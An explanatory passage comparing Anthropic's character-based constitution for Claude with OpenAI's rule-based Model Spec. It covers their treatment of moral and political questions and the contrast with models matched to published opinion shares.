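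Anthropic guides its Claude models with a written constitution. According to thezvi, it emphasizes character and virtue, while the Model Spec relies on principles and rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to approach moral questions with humility, to give balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer opinions about them. Training a model to have a good character requires a view of which traits are good, so this approach depends more openly on a moral ideal than matching does. It can also include honesty, which none of the four main questionnaires scores separately.

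Both companies therefore combine stated values with balanced treatment of contested questions, and neither uses how common an opinion is as the target for its model's answers. Publishing the rules does not guarantee that the models follow them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Outsiders could more easily test whether a matched model meets its target, because they can count its answers and compare them with the published shares. Under the companies' rules, a Democrat and a Republican may disagree about whether a summary of a court decision is objective.
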